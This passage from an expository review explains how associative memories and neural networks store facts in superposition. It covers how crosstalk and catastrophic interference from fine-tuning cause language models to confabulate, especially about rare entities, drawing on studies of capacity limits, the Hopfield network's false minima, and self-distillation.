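Reading *W* with the key for Poland gives (1.0, 0.6), so Warsaw scores 1.0 and Paris 0.6. Reading it with the key for France gives (0.6, 1.0), so Paris scores higher. The correct capital has the higher score in both cases, despite the crosstalk.

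Perpendicular keys would remove the crosstalk, but a space with *d* dimensions has room for only *d* of them. Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, point out that such a memory holds only *d* facts, although its table contains *d*² numbers. Superposition stores more facts in the same table by letting keys overlap, which adds some noise.

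### Working out the noise

Two random directions in a space with a large number of dimensions, *d*, are almost perpendicular. Their overlap is typically about 1/√*d*, or 0.03 when *d* is 1,000, and is as likely to be negative as positive. Every stored fact contributes to the score of a wrong answer. Each contribution is the product of two such overlaps, one between keys and one between answers, so its typical size is 1/*d*. Because positive and negative contributions partly cancel, *N* of them add up to about √*N*/*d*.

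The right answer scores about 1. A single wrong answer rarely comes close, but the right one has to beat the best of them all. With *M* candidates, the highest wrong score is about √(2 ln *M*) times the typical noise. Barnfield, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory*, use this argument for the case where every fact has its own answer. The memory then works for a typical fact as long as

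$$\frac{\sqrt{N}}{d}\sqrt{2 \ln M} < 1, \qquad \text{or} \qquad N < \frac{d^2}{2 \ln M}$$

With 1,000 dimensions and 10,000 candidate answers, the limit is roughly 54,000 facts, compared with 1,000 for perpendicular keys.

| Stored facts | Typical noise on one answer | Highest wrong score |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.03 | 0.14 |
| 5,000 | 0.07 | 0.30 |
| 20,000 | 0.14 | 0.61 |
| 54,000 | 0.23 | 1.00 |
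| 100,000 | 0.32 | 1.36 |

The limit marks where recall breaks down, but it does not guarantee that 54,000 facts can be recalled reliably. Crosstalk also moves the right answer's score up or down, and there is a little more noise because about five facts share each of the 10,000 answers. If the noise is normally distributed, about 40% of questions would already get a wrong answer with 54,000 facts.

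Retrieving every fact correctly is harder. Barnfield and colleagues prove that a plain sum can do this if *d*² is more than 8*N* ln *N*, which allows about 13,000 facts when *d* is 1,000 and each fact has its own answer. The best possible table of the same size needs only 2*N* ln *N*, so it can hold about 46,000. These formulas are exact only for very large memories. Trained tables of moderate size held more than the formula predicts in simulations from *Factual recall in linear associative memories* (Giorlandino, Goldt and Maillard, 2026).

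Giorlandino and colleagues also explain why training stores four times as many facts as adding them together in a plain sum. In a plain sum, the scores of right answers vary widely, so some score far higher than they need to beat their best rival, while others lose to it. Training brings each right answer's score to just above its best rival's and leaves the wrong answers' scores spread out as before. Barnfield and colleagues reach the same limit by repairing a plain sum. They store all the facts as a plain sum in most of the dimensions, find the facts that come out wrong or only barely right, and use the remaining dimensions to strengthen those.

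### Several facts about one subject

In ACT-R, a concept's link to each fact weakens as the concept takes part in more facts. When facts are stored as a plain sum in the weights *W*, a larger fan adds competing answers without weakening the target. If the lawyer is in the park, the church and the bank, reading *W* with the key for "lawyer" returns all three places, each with a score of 1.0.

The rivals cause errors when the question has only one right answer. Nichani and colleagues build the key for such a question by adding a vector for the subject to a vector for the relation, such as "France" plus "capital". After scaling to length 1, this key overlaps by 0.5 with the key for "France" plus "president". Asking for the capital then gives Paris a score of 1.0 and the president 0.5. If every score has random noise of about 0.2, a single rival outscores Paris 4% of the time. At least one rival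 outscores Paris 9% of the time when there are three, and 28% of the time when there are 19. Errors therefore increase with fan, although the average score for Paris stays the same.

A recognition test gives the memory both parts of a pair, such as the lawyer and the bank, and asks how well they go together. The score is

$$v^{\top} W k = \sum_i (v \cdot v_i)(k \cdot k_i)$$

This is a form of global matching, in which the similarity of two pairs is the similarity of their places times the similarity of their people. Suppose the vectors for any two people overlap by 0.1, and so do those for any two places. With a fan of 20, a target scores 4.8 and a recombined foil 4.0, as in the earlier example of global matching. The only difference is that each pair that shares neither part adds 0.01.

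If the vectors are random, the average score for foils stays at zero as the fan grows, but the scores spread out more. When *d* is 1,000, the spread increases from about 0.04 with a fan of 1 to 0.20 with a fan of 20. GPT-4.1's scores for foils rose as well as spreading out, so overlapping vectors describe them better than random ones do. However, those pairs were in the model's context window, not in its weights.

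As fan increases, people also respond more slowly and sometimes miss studied pairs. The sum predicts the misses only when the person has to choose one answer, and it cannot predict the slowing because nothing in it takes time.

### Old and new answers to the same cue

Addition gives the same result in any order. If a memory stores house–rent and then house–lease, both responses score 1.0, and the table doesn't record which came first. Old and new learning therefore interfere with each other equally. Recency has no effect on the scores, but practice does, since storing house–lease three times gives "lease" a score of 3.0.

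People behave differently, with strong retroactive interference at first and more proactive interference later. A sum can reproduce this if the key also includes the context of learning, as in Mensink and Raaijmakers's model. For example, each key might be the sum of a vector for "house" and a vector for the context, with equal weight on each. Right after the second list, the context at the test might overlap by 0.9 with the second list's context and by 0.5 with the first's. "Lease" then scores 0.95 and "rent" 0.75. Some days later, the context at the test might overlap by 0.3 with each list's context, and both responses would score 0.65.

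Each training step in a language model depends on the errors the model currently makes, so learning is not plain addition, and the order of the material can affect the result. According to *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, a new fact disturbs an old one in proportion to the overlap between their keys.

### A cue with no stored fact

The most useful prediction for confabulation is that the memory can respond strongly to a cue it has never stored. Suppose that *W* contains nothing about a scholar, but her key overlaps by 0.4 with the keys of three stored scholars who all studied at MIT. Reading *W* with her key gives "MIT" a score of 3 × 0.4, or 1.2. Reading it with the key of a stored fact that has no related neighbours gives the correct answer a score of only 1.0. The memory returns the false answer more strongly than the true one, even though every fact stored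 in it is correct.

The word "sleep" gained its advantage in the MINERVA 2 example in much the same way, because several partial matches all supported it. The matches have to agree for this to happen. If the three scholars wrote different dissertations, each title scores only 0.4, and random noise decides which one wins. An interference account therefore predicts that a model will be fairly consistent when it invents a detail that similar people share, such as a university, and inconsistent when it invents a unique one, such as a title. The three titles attributed to Kalai do not test this prediction because they came from three different chatbots, but asking one chatbot the same questions many times would test it.

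Refusing to answer whenever the highest score is low can catch such errors when the memory is nearly empty. With 5,000 facts and 1,000 dimensions, a cue that resembles no stored fact gets a highest score of about 0.3, far below the 1.0 of a stored fact. With 54,000 facts, its highest score is close to 1.0, so the score no longer reliably separates the two.

The length of the retrieved vector doesn't help either. At 54,000 facts, the crosstalk has a length of about 7.4 and the stored answer has a length of 1, so adding the answer hardly changes the total length. The memory can find the right answer among the candidates only because the crosstalk is spread over a thousand dimensions, while the answer lies along one direction.

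A model could store a list of the questions it can answer, but this takes up memory too. *The Cost of Compression* (2026) counts the bits needed to store the answers separately from the bits needed to record which questions have one. Choosing among 10,000 answers takes 13.3 bits per fact, or about 720,000 bits for 54,000 facts. If each fact is about a different person, recording which 54,000 of a million possible names are known takes roughly another 300,000 bits. The paper also distinguishes between errors on facts that were missing from training and errors on facts that the model saw but could not store reliably in limited space. A memory near its limit makes both kinds of error, because it mixes up known facts and answers unknown questions with similar strength.

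### How trained networks keep facts apart

A plain sum fails badly on questions that trained models answer easily. Suppose each key combines a subject with a relation, and 50 stored countries have English as an official language. The key for "Poland" plus "official language" overlaps by 0.5 with each of their keys, so English scores 25 and Polish scores 1. Even three such countries would be enough for English to outscore Polish. Yet all but the smallest models in Fouilhé and colleagues' study recalled official languages well, so they cannot store facts as a plain sum of keys like these.

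In Nichani and colleagues' theorems, the capacity of a linear memory can fall from about *d*² to about *d* when many cues share an answer. Their transformer construction stores the facts in a multilayer perceptron, whose hidden layer must be at least about as wide as the largest number of facts with the same answer.

One way to reduce crosstalk is to choose weights that cancel the overlap between keys. For Poland and France, the table

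$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -0.75 \\ 0 & 1.25 \end{pmatrix}$$

returns exactly (1, 0) for Poland and exactly (0, 1) for France, although their keys still overlap by 0.6. The negative number subtracts the part of the French key that would otherwise point to Warsaw.

Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*, prove that a multilayer perceptron is equivalent to a sum of stored answers with this kind of correction. The network first transforms the keys, and a step called whitening then adjusts for overlaps among the transformed keys. The theorem applies to nearly any such network, trained or not, because it takes the network's own outputs as the stored answers. It can therefore be used to analyse crosstalk in these networks, but it is not evidence that training arranges facts in a particular way.

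A nonlinear readout is another way to reduce crosstalk. Nichani and colleagues show how a multilayer perceptron can weight each stored answer by a power of the overlap between keys, instead of by the overlap itself:

$$F(k) \approx \sum_i (k_i \cdot k)^p\, v_i$$

A stored fact keeps its score of 1, while partial matches shrink.

| Power *p* | Unknown scholar, "MIT" | Other fact about the same subject |
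|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.20 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.19 | 0.13 |

Squaring the overlaps already makes the false answer "MIT" much weaker than a true one, and MINERVA 2 cubes its similarities for the same purpose. But higher powers alone do not solve the problem of the 50 English-speaking countries, whose combined score is still 6.25 when *p* is 3. A network also has to remove what their keys have in common.

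Nonlinearity also helps separate features that rarely occur together. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two features stored in a single dimension. One feature adds its value to a number and the other subtracts its value. If the number is 3, a readout that treats positive values as the first feature and negative values as the second gives 3 for the first feature and 0 for the second. This is correct unless both features are present. If each is present on 1% of inputs, independently of the other, they coincide on only one input in 10,000. As the features become rarer, this readout recovers nearly all the variation in both, whereas a linear readout can never recover more than half.

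### Capacity set by the number of parameters

With these advantages, a network can store facts in proportion to its number of parameters, apart from a logarithmic factor. Nichani and colleagues trained small single-layer transformers on invented facts and measured the largest set each could recall with at least 99% accuracy. The size of this set grew in proportion to the total number of parameters across many network shapes. With 1,024 facts, more attention parameters could also make up for a smaller multilayer perceptron, or the reverse, as long as attention remained large enough to pick out the relevant words.

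In Garcia and colleagues' analysis, crosstalk in a multilayer perceptron with *F* facts, *d* inputs and *m* hidden units grows as

$$\sqrt{\frac{F \log F}{m\,d}}$$

when keys and answers point in random directions. Widening the hidden layer therefore adds capacity without adding dimensions to the keys. For keys and answers that crowd together, the formula has further factors that increase the crosstalk. Facts about similar subjects thus use up capacity faster than the same number of unrelated facts.

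The perceptron also has to work from an imperfect cue. Garcia and colleagues placed one that had already learned a set of facts inside a transformer, where attention had to find the relevant key among irrelevant tokens. On its own, the perceptron could recall every fact as long as each right answer scored higher than the wrong ones by any margin. Inside the transformer, recall became reliable only when the margin was larger, because attention supplied a slightly distorted key.

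These results show that suitable weights exist and that training can find good ones in small networks, but not how much data or how many parameters training needs. In *Learning to Recall with Transformers Beyond Orthogonal Embeddings*, Vural, Bietti and colleagues (2026) studied a transformer that represented tokens as random, overlapping vectors and had to find a marked token in a sequence and give its associated answer. They analysed only three steps of gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting weights to reduce errors. For short sequences, the number of parameters needed grew in proportion to the number of associations, which is close to the best possible.

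Long sequences were much harder. When the sequence was about as long as the vocabulary, a model without a multilayer perceptron needed roughly 100 times as many parameters to store ten times as many associations. With considerably more training examples, the same increase required about 26 times as many parameters. Training for 16 passes through the data brought the requirement close to the optimum. A model may therefore lack some facts because training did not pick them out from the surrounding text, even though its weights had room for them.

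Nichani and colleagues also found a source of false answers that does not depend on overlapping subjects. Early in training, their model learned which answers fit a relation before it learned which answer belonged to each subject. At this stage, a model asked for the capital of France would name the capital of a random country. In one experiment with eight possible answers per relation, the model's error plateaued at the level expected from guessing randomly among the eight, then fell to zero.

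The token vectors in that experiment were perpendicular, so crosstalk between similar names cannot explain the wrong capitals. The model had not yet learned to use the subject. A plausible false answer of the right kind, such as a wrong capital, is therefore not enough to show interference in a language model. If interference were the cause, the answer should belong to a subject with a similar key.

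### False minima

The memories so far choose from a fixed list of answers. In 1982 John Hopfield described a network that reconstructs a whole pattern from part of it. Each of its *d* units has the value +1 or −1, and the table of connections is again a sum over the stored patterns, with each pattern as both key and value. Starting from an incomplete or damaged pattern, the units update one at a time until none changes. These changes lower an energy function, so the network stops at a minimum of that function.

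Giorlandino and colleagues note that such a network can store about 0.14*d* random patterns, or about 140 with 1,000 units. This is far fewer than the 54,000 facts in the earlier example because the network has to reproduce a whole pattern, which is harder than picking the best candidate from a list.

Some of the minima are not stored patterns. Suppose a large network has stored three random patterns, and each unit is set to the value it has in at least two of them. This blend agrees with each stored pattern on about three quarters of the units. The input to each unit is close to half the sum of its three stored values, which has the same sign as the majority value. No unit changes, so the blend is stable, just as a stored pattern would be.

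Hoover, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Dense Associative Memory with Epanechnikov Energy*, state that false memories in classical networks appear once the network is loaded beyond its capacity. The three-pattern blend is an exception, since three patterns are far fewer than 140. Their own network creates false memories at any load and still retrieves every original exactly. Each stored pattern affects only the region within a certain distance of it. Where several regions overlap, a new minimum can form at the average of their patterns.

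Two patterns on a line, at positions 0 and 1, are enough to show this. Each has a reach of 0.7, beyond which it has no influence. Within that reach, its influence is 1 − (distance/0.7)². The total influence is 1.00 at each pattern, falls to 0.82 at position 0.3, and rises again to 0.98 at the midpoint, 0.5. A state that starts near the midpoint will settle there, in a false memory almost as deep as the true ones.

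Hoover and colleagues applied the method to images of handwritten digits and everyday objects, represented so that averaging two images can produce a realistic third. The network produced about ten times as many memories as a standard version. Many were plausible new images, though some were blurry. The researchers mention a possible parallel with hallucinations in language models.

The parallel is loose. A language model predicts a token by passing the input through its layers once, without letting its state settle into a minimum. The standard version of the network is mathematically closer to attention, but it forms a blended memory only when the valleys of the original patterns merge, and the originals are then lost as separate memories. False minima still show that a memory can produce something it never stored while all its true memories remain intact. The unknown scholar at MIT is the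 closer analogy for a language model, because that error needs only a single readout.

### Do real models use superposition?

The strongest argument that facts share weights comes from counting how many facts a model can store. Nichani and colleagues cite experiments in which language models stored facts in proportion to their number of parameters. A linear memory with perpendicular keys could not match this, since a table of a million numbers would hold only a thousand facts. Garcia and colleagues add that storing each fact in its own neuron would fall short of the observed rate. Facts must therefore share weights in some way, but we can't tell from these counts how much their keys overlap or whether the overlap causes errors.

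Direct evidence of superposition comes from a model's internal vectors. Sparse autoencoders are separate networks that learn to describe each vector as a combination of a few directions from a long list. The list typically contains many more directions than the model has dimensions, and many appear to stand for recognisable topics. Smith and colleagues cite such studies as confirmation of superposition.

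Shi and colleagues are more cautious, because the true features of a trained model are unknown and the list can't be checked against them. On several common tests, sparse autoencoders whose directions barely moved from their random starting points scored nearly as well as fully trained ones. A neuron that responds to several topics does not prove that the topics interfere either, because their directions could be perpendicular to each other without lining up with individual neurons. To show that a model uses a direction, researchers need to alter that direction and observe the expected change in behaviour.

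The evidence of overlap is more direct for facts about the same subject. Duan and colleagues found that two facts about one person had nearly identical keys in GPT-J. For different subjects, the evidence comes from errors and is only suggestive. *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025) examined scholarly references written by a model and found that it sometimes mixed up the details of papers with similar titles and authors, even highly cited ones. Crowded keys would produce errors like this. But finished references don't show how an error arose, and a model could also mix two papers by starting with the title of one and continuing with a more common sequence of words from the other.

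## How training on new facts damages old ones

In the associative memory described in the previous section, each new fact adds some crosstalk to old facts with similar keys. In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen found that a trained network can suffer far worse damage, which they called catastrophic interference. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) describes how they taught a small network 17 sums involving the number one, such as 5 + 1, until it got them all right. They then trained it on 17 sums involving the number two. The network got only 20% of the old sums right within five rounds of the new training, 1% after ten rounds, and none by the fifteenth.

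They also gave a network the A-B, A-C task to compare it with Barnes and Underwood's participants, who could still recall more than half of the first list after mastering the second. The network received each cue with a pattern that identified the list, so it had the information it needed to keep "rent" and "lease" apart. It still lost nearly all of the first list before it gave any correct response from the second. Competition from the new responses is unlikely to explain this loss, because the network had not yet learned them when it lost the old ones.

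Ratcliff (1990), in *Connectionist models of recognition memory*, found the same rapid loss in networks trained on items one after another and then tested on recognizing them. People normally get better at telling studied items from new ones as they study more, but with more training the networks either got worse or alternated between improving and declining.

Standard training does not protect what a network learned from earlier examples that depend on the same weights as the current ones. French therefore attributed forgetting to overlap between the network's internal representations. When he made fewer units active for each item, the items shared fewer weights and the network forgot less. Reducing this overlap usually makes the network worse at handling new examples, however, because it generalises by treating similar items alike.

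The loss can also be smaller than it looks. Phil Hetherington and Mark Seidenberg measured how long a network took to relearn the old items and found that it often needed very little retraining. Some of the old learning had therefore survived in the weights, even though the network could no longer produce the answers. Later experiments also found cases where less of the old learning survived.

### Two learning systems

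McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly (1995), in *Why there are complementary learning systems in the hippocampus and neocortex*, argue that the brain uses two learning systems. The hippocampus stores a new experience quickly, then helps to reactivate it in the neocortex, the brain's outer layer, where the connections change only a little each time. This would explain why damage to the hippocampus disrupts recent memories but leaves old ones intact.

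They showed the advantage of slow learning with a network already trained on facts about plants and animals. They then taught it that a penguin is a bird that can swim but cannot fly. When trained on the penguin alone, the network learned quickly but began to classify other animals, and to some extent plants, as able to swim but not fly. Mixing the penguin with the other facts, a method known as interleaving, made learning much slower but hardly disturbed the facts the network had already learned.

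According to the theory, replay from the hippocampus lets the neocortex interleave new and old material without the person having to encounter all the old material again. In recordings from rats, hippocampal cells that were active together while a rat explored tended to be active together again when it slept. This shows that replay happens, but not that it protects old memories.

The hippocampus must also keep its own memories apart. O'Reilly and Norman, in *Hippocampal and neocortical contributions to memory*, point out that a far smaller share of its cells fire at any one time than in the neocortex, which reduces the overlap between memories. They call this pattern separation, and it is essentially the remedy French tried in networks.

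### Fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts

Developers often fine-tune a language model so that it answers questions in a particular way. In 2024 Zorik Gekhman and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model on facts it had not already learned made it give more wrong answers to questions it had previously answered correctly. Guy Kaplan and colleagues reproduced this finding and looked for its cause in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*. Gekhman co-wrote that paper, so it is not an independent replication.

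The researchers first sorted facts by asking Qwen2.5-1.5B, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, each question 20 times, with different worked examples in the prompt. They counted a fact as known if the model was right every time and as unknown if it was never right. They then trained the model on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts, such as the capital of a state or the language of a book, and tested it on known facts that were not in the training set.

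In the first one or two passes through the data, the model learned the question format, and its accuracy on the test facts reached 93%. Accuracy then fell by 15 percentage points as the model learned the unknown facts. When the researchers left out the unknown facts, accuracy stayed at about 96%, so the loss came from those facts rather than from fine-tuning alone.

| What training could change | New facts learned | Accuracy on known facts outside the training set |
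|---|---|---|
| All weights | 95% | 78% |
| Multilayer perceptrons only | 94% | 78% |
| Attention layers only | 1% | 93% |
| All weights, with self-distillation | 93% | 91% |
| All weights, no new facts in the training set | – | 96% |

Training only the attention layers protects the old facts because the model learns almost none of the new ones. This is useful if a developer only wants to teach a format. However, the study contradicts itself on how much of the attention weights can be trained safely. According to its appendix on larger models, old facts are protected only when a single attention matrix is trained, and training all the attention weights is not enough. The detailed results for the small model show good protection in both cases.

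Self-distillation lets the model learn the new facts as well. Kaplan and colleagues first trained the model on known facts for one pass and kept a frozen copy of it. They then trained it on all the facts, with a penalty whenever its probabilities for the next token moved away from those of the copy:

$$\text{loss} = \text{error on the training answers} + \lambda \times \text{distance from the frozen copy}$$

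The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty. With a larger λ, the model forgot less but learned new facts more slowly. Penalizing changes to the weights themselves worked less well. The best of the alternatives, which trains a small set of added weights, left accuracy on the old facts at 83%.

Two larger models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, lost somewhat less accuracy on the old facts. They ended at 85% to 86% when the training set included the new facts and at 95% to 97% when it didn't.

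The evidence from ordinary training data is weaker. The small model's factual accuracy started at 82%, peaked at 87%, and fell to 80% after fine-tuning on 15,000 general instructions and answers. The test had only 229 questions, so the net loss was about six.

### Similar names and random identifiers

Kaplan and colleagues considered three explanations for the loss. The model might have learned to guess, because training rewarded it for answering questions about facts it had not learned. It might have run out of capacity, so that new facts displaced old ones. Or the new facts might have interfered with old facts that had similar internal representations.

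To separate these explanations, they taught the model which country each of a set of invented places was in. Some places had names made from pieces of real ones, such as Bergadena, from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random identifiers, such as Loc_fcfb46ee. The questions, countries and training method were the same for both. The number of new facts ranged from a thousand to a million, and the model learned all of them in every case.

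Training on a million name-like places lowered accuracy on known facts by 39 percentage points, while training on a million identifiers lowered it by about 4. This suggests that the damage did not come from new facts taking up room, since the identifiers should then have done similar damage. The model also had plenty of room. Choosing among about 200 countries takes fewer than 8 bits, so a million answers take less than 8 million bits, and the model had 1.5 billion parameters. The result does not show what would happen in a nearly full model, where the effects of similarity and limited room would be harder to separate because similar keys also reduce the number of facts a network can hold.

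The researchers then made the names gradually less name-like by replacing one or two of their parts with pieces of random identifiers. Before fine-tuning, they measured how similar the model's internal vectors for these names were to its vectors for real cities. They then taught the model 10,000 new facts of each kind.

| Invented places | Average similarity to real cities | Loss on known facts (percentage points) |
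|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 |
| Names with two random parts | 0.58 | 3.8 |
| Names with one random part | 0.64 | 7.2 |
| Name-like places | 0.71 | 10.3 |

This is the best evidence so far that overlap between different subjects causes errors in a trained language model. The researchers controlled which new facts the model learned and could predict the order of the losses from measurements they made beforehand.

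The experiment is less decisive against learned guessing. It rules out a habit of guessing on every question, since training on the identifiers would have produced that habit just as well. But a model could learn to guess only when a question contains something that looks like a place name. That habit would also affect Milan, and it would weaken as the invented names looked less like places. The wrong answers could help distinguish this habit from interference. If Bergadena's key disturbs Milan's, the model should tend to put Milan in the countries it learned for the most similar invented names. A model that is only guessing should not favor those countries.

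### The overlap formula

The researchers' formula starts from the same associative memory *W* as the previous section. One training step on the new fact that Bergadena is in Greece changes the memory by

$$\Delta W = \eta\,(u_{\text{Greece}} - \bar u)\,k_{\text{Bergadena}}^{\top}$$

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the size of each step, *u*<sub>Greece</sub> is the vector for the answer, and *k*<sub>Bergadena</sub> is the key. *ū* is the average of all the answer vectors, weighted by the model's current probability for each answer. As the probability of Greece approaches 1, *ū* approaches *u*<sub>Greece</sub> and the change shrinks toward zero. This explains why forgetting of old facts levels off once the model has learned the new ones.

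When the model later looks up Milan, the score of any answer *y* has changed by

$$\delta_y = \eta\;\big(u_y \cdot (u_{\text{Greece}} - \bar u)\big)\;\big(k_{\text{Bergadena}} \cdot k_{\text{Milan}}\big)$$

The last factor is the overlap between the two keys. Suppose η is 0.1, the answer vectors are perpendicular, and the model initially gives Greece almost no probability for Bergadena. If the keys overlap by 0.7, one step raises Greece's score for Milan by 0.07. If Italy led Greece by 0.5, eight such steps on similar names would put Greece ahead. With an overlap of 0.05, it would take more than a hundred steps.

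In the experiment, the invented places were spread over many countries, so the changes partly cancelled out. What remains behaves like random noise, and the chance of losing an old fact is approximately

$$P(\text{forget}) \approx g\!\left(\frac{m}{\eta\sqrt{S/d}}\right), \qquad S = M \times \text{average squared overlap}$$

*M* is the number of new facts, *d* is the number of dimensions, and *m* is the right answer's lead over its closest rival. Because *g* is decreasing, a larger lead makes forgetting less likely. Quadrupling the number of new facts doubles the noise, and so does doubling every overlap. A fact with twice the lead is therefore no more likely to be forgotten after four times as many new facts.

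Another result fits the role of *m*. The model had got some facts right on only some of its 20 attempts, so their lead was probably small. Accuracy on these facts fell 21 points, from 64% to 43%, while accuracy on the reliably known facts fell 13 points from its level before fine-tuning. Facts that the model barely knew did not follow the formula. Accuracy on them fell from about 16% to 5% when the training set contained only known facts, and hardly changed when it also contained new ones.

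The formula has a more serious problem with the measured similarities. A million identifiers with an average similarity of 0.45 give an *S* of at least 200,000. Ten thousand name-like places give at most 10,000, because no squared overlap can exceed 1. The identifiers should therefore have done more damage, but they caused a loss of about 4 points, while the name-like places caused a loss of 10. Kaplan and colleagues claim only that the formula predicts the order of the losses, and here it gets the order wrong if the measured similarities are the overlaps that matter. They may not be, because all the model's vectors could share a common component that raises every similarity but plays no part in retrieval.

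The derivation also assumes that keys stay fixed during training. In the experiment with 10,000 new facts, the vectors for known places moved about twice as far from their original directions when the new facts used name-like places as when they used identifiers. New facts may therefore damage old ones by moving their keys as well as by changing the answers those keys retrieve.

### How the damage begins

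In *How do language models learn facts?* (2025), Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues studied the loss of old facts in small models that they trained from scratch, which let them control everything the models learned. The training text was biographies of invented people, each with six attributes, such as birthplace and employer.

Like the model in Nichani and colleagues' experiment, these models learned which answers were plausible before they learned which belonged to each person. In between, their performance stopped improving for a period that grew almost in proportion to the number of people. During this plateau, the attention layers learned to bring information from a person's name to the position where the model predicted an attribute. Giving a new model the attention patterns of a trained one eliminated the plateau.

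When the models began to recall people in the training text, they also began to give confident wrong answers about people who were not in it. Until then, they had spread their predictions over the plausible answers. They remained less confident about people outside the text than about people they had learned about.

Zucchet and colleagues then took a model with 44 million parameters that had learned about 64,000 people and fine-tuned it on new ones. Within a few hundred steps, its knowledge of the original people collapsed, before it had learned much about the new ones, as also happened in McCloskey and Cohen's network. Training on more new people made the collapse worse. Fine-tuning on people who appeared rarely in the original training text did not cause this collapse and raised accuracy on them from about 50% to nearly 70%.

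The model's attention patterns barely changed while it was forgetting. A small network with no attention layers showed the same collapse, which suggests that the damage occurs mainly in the multilayer perceptrons. This agrees with the result that training Qwen's perceptrons alone caused the full loss.

The researchers also tried replay, mixing biographies of the original people into the new material. This reduced the final loss and helped the model recover, but it did not prevent the initial drop.

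These experiments, by a different group, also support the finding that new facts can damage old ones. They did not vary how similar the new names were to the old ones, so they do not test the overlap explanation. The figures for invented places come from the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, and the largest model that Kaplan and colleagues fine-tuned has 8 billion parameters, so their results do not show how strongly overlap affects much larger models.

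### Similarity, speed and interleaving in people

In both people and language models, new learning does more harm when its cues resemble the old ones, but the kind of harm can differ. Learning invented facts about George Washington only slowed people down, whereas Qwen, after training on new facts, gave wrong answers about real places those facts never mentioned.

In people, interference also depends on how the old and new responses are related. When Kaplan and colleagues paired a million name-like places with real countries, invented countries or random labels, the loss was 38 to 41 points in each case. They varied the kind of answer but not how closely it resembled the old one, so this only partly tests for the human pattern.

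The speed of the loss is harder to compare. McCloskey and Cohen's network forgot nearly everything within ten rounds, whereas Qwen lost 15 points and then stopped declining. Earlier training may explain part of the difference. French's *Catastrophic interference in connectionist networks* summarises a workshop where Hetherington reported that interference almost vanished in small networks that had first learned many items of the same type. Their earlier learning led them to represent new items with less overlap. Qwen had been trained on a vast amount of text about real places, yet it still lost facts about them, so earlier training does not always provide this protection.

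The review *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) describes deep networks as almost completely unable to learn continually. That is too strong for the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models, which kept about 85% of the known facts. The percentage alone is a poor basis for comparison with people, because a person in an interference experiment might study ten new pairs, while these models learned thousands of new facts over many passes.

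Interleaving protected the facts that Qwen rehearsed far better than other facts of the same kind. Half of its training set consisted of facts it already knew, and it still answered 99% of those correctly at the end. The 15-point loss was on known facts outside the training set. Using interleaving to protect everything a model knows could require much of the original training text, which outside researchers usually don't have, whereas self-distillation needs only a copy of the model.

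People can keep old knowledge without encountering every old fact again, which complementary learning systems theory attributes to replay inside the brain. An experiment with rats suggests that this protection has limits. French describes rats that learned to expect food after 40 seconds, then after 8, and then after 40 again. They adjusted to 40 seconds no faster the second time, as if nothing remained of the first learning. Rats that had initially learned both intervals together could later switch between them quickly. Rats have a second learning system, the hippocampus, but it did not prevent the loss when they learned the intervals one after the other.

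## Whether interference explains confabulation about rare entities

Language models confabulate mainly about people, places and topics that few texts mention. Large models seldom make mistakes about the title of Albert Einstein's dissertation, as Kalai and colleagues note, but chatbots have more trouble with the title of Adam Kalai's. At first sight, this counts against interference as the cause. Far more recorded facts involve Einstein than Kalai, so Einstein's name has a much larger fan. If fan alone determined how hard a fact is to retrieve, chatbots should have more trouble with Einstein's title.

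### The strength of a fact and the number of its rivals

The puzzle can be resolved by separating how strongly a fact is learned from how many other facts compete with it. Suppose a training text mentions Einstein a million times, spread evenly over a thousand facts, and mentions an obscure scholar three times, each time with a different fact. Einstein's name has more than 300 times as many facts attached to it, but each appeared a thousand times instead of once. Repetition can outweigh the interference from a larger fan, as it does for experts who have met the same facts for years.

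The scholar's main rivals are not the other two facts about her. They are strong facts about better-known people, which add crosstalk when the model reads its weights with her name. In the associative memory described earlier, every fact had a strength of 1. Suppose instead that a memory with 1,000 dimensions and random keys holds 50,000 facts, and that 1,000 of them are famous and have a strength of 20. The typical noise on one wrong answer is then

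$$\frac{\sqrt{1{,}000 \times 20^2 + 49{,}000 \times 1^2}}{1{,}000} \approx 0.67$$

With 10,000 candidate answers, the highest wrong score is about 2.9. The correct answer scores about 20 for a famous fact, well above that, but only about 1 for a rare fact, so the memory usually gets rare facts wrong. If all 50,000 facts had a strength of 1, the highest wrong score would be just under 1, and the memory would get most of the rare facts right.

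Interference can therefore produce errors mainly about rare entities. Several other causes can too, and the frequency of errors alone does not distinguish between them.

### Model size and topic frequency

The largest dataset on this question comes from Smith and colleagues, who collected 8,913 scholarly references from their 38 models. An automated service called SourceVerify compared each reference's title, authors, year, publisher and identifier with public databases. The researchers multiplied the result by a relevance rating to get a quality score between 0 and 1. In a check against human reviewers, the service never accepted an invented reference as real, though it failed to confirm some real ones. The lead author co-founded the service, so his four co-authors ran that check without using his ratings.

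For 16 models with 1 to 405 billion parameters, all of which use every parameter for every token, the following curve fitted best:

$$\text{quality} = \sigma(1.48 \log_{10} P + 0.46 \log_{10} S - 5.19), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

*P* is the number of parameters in billions, and *S* is the number of published works on the topic. The table applies the formula to two of the 24 topics.

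| Parameters | Climate change (1.2 million works) | School dropout prevention in rural areas (32 works) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 0.26 | 0.04 |
| 70 billion | 0.58 | 0.15 |
| 405 billion | 0.81 | 0.35 |

A tenfold increase in model size raises the score as much as a 1,600-fold increase in published work. Across the 384 combinations of model and topic, size explains 42% of the variance and topic frequency another 18%, for a total of 60%. Much of the rest must come from training, since models of the same size differed in quality by up to 0.23. Smith and colleagues also report that the explained variance rises to 74–94% within single model families. Those figures are less impressive because each comes from a line fitted to only three to six models.

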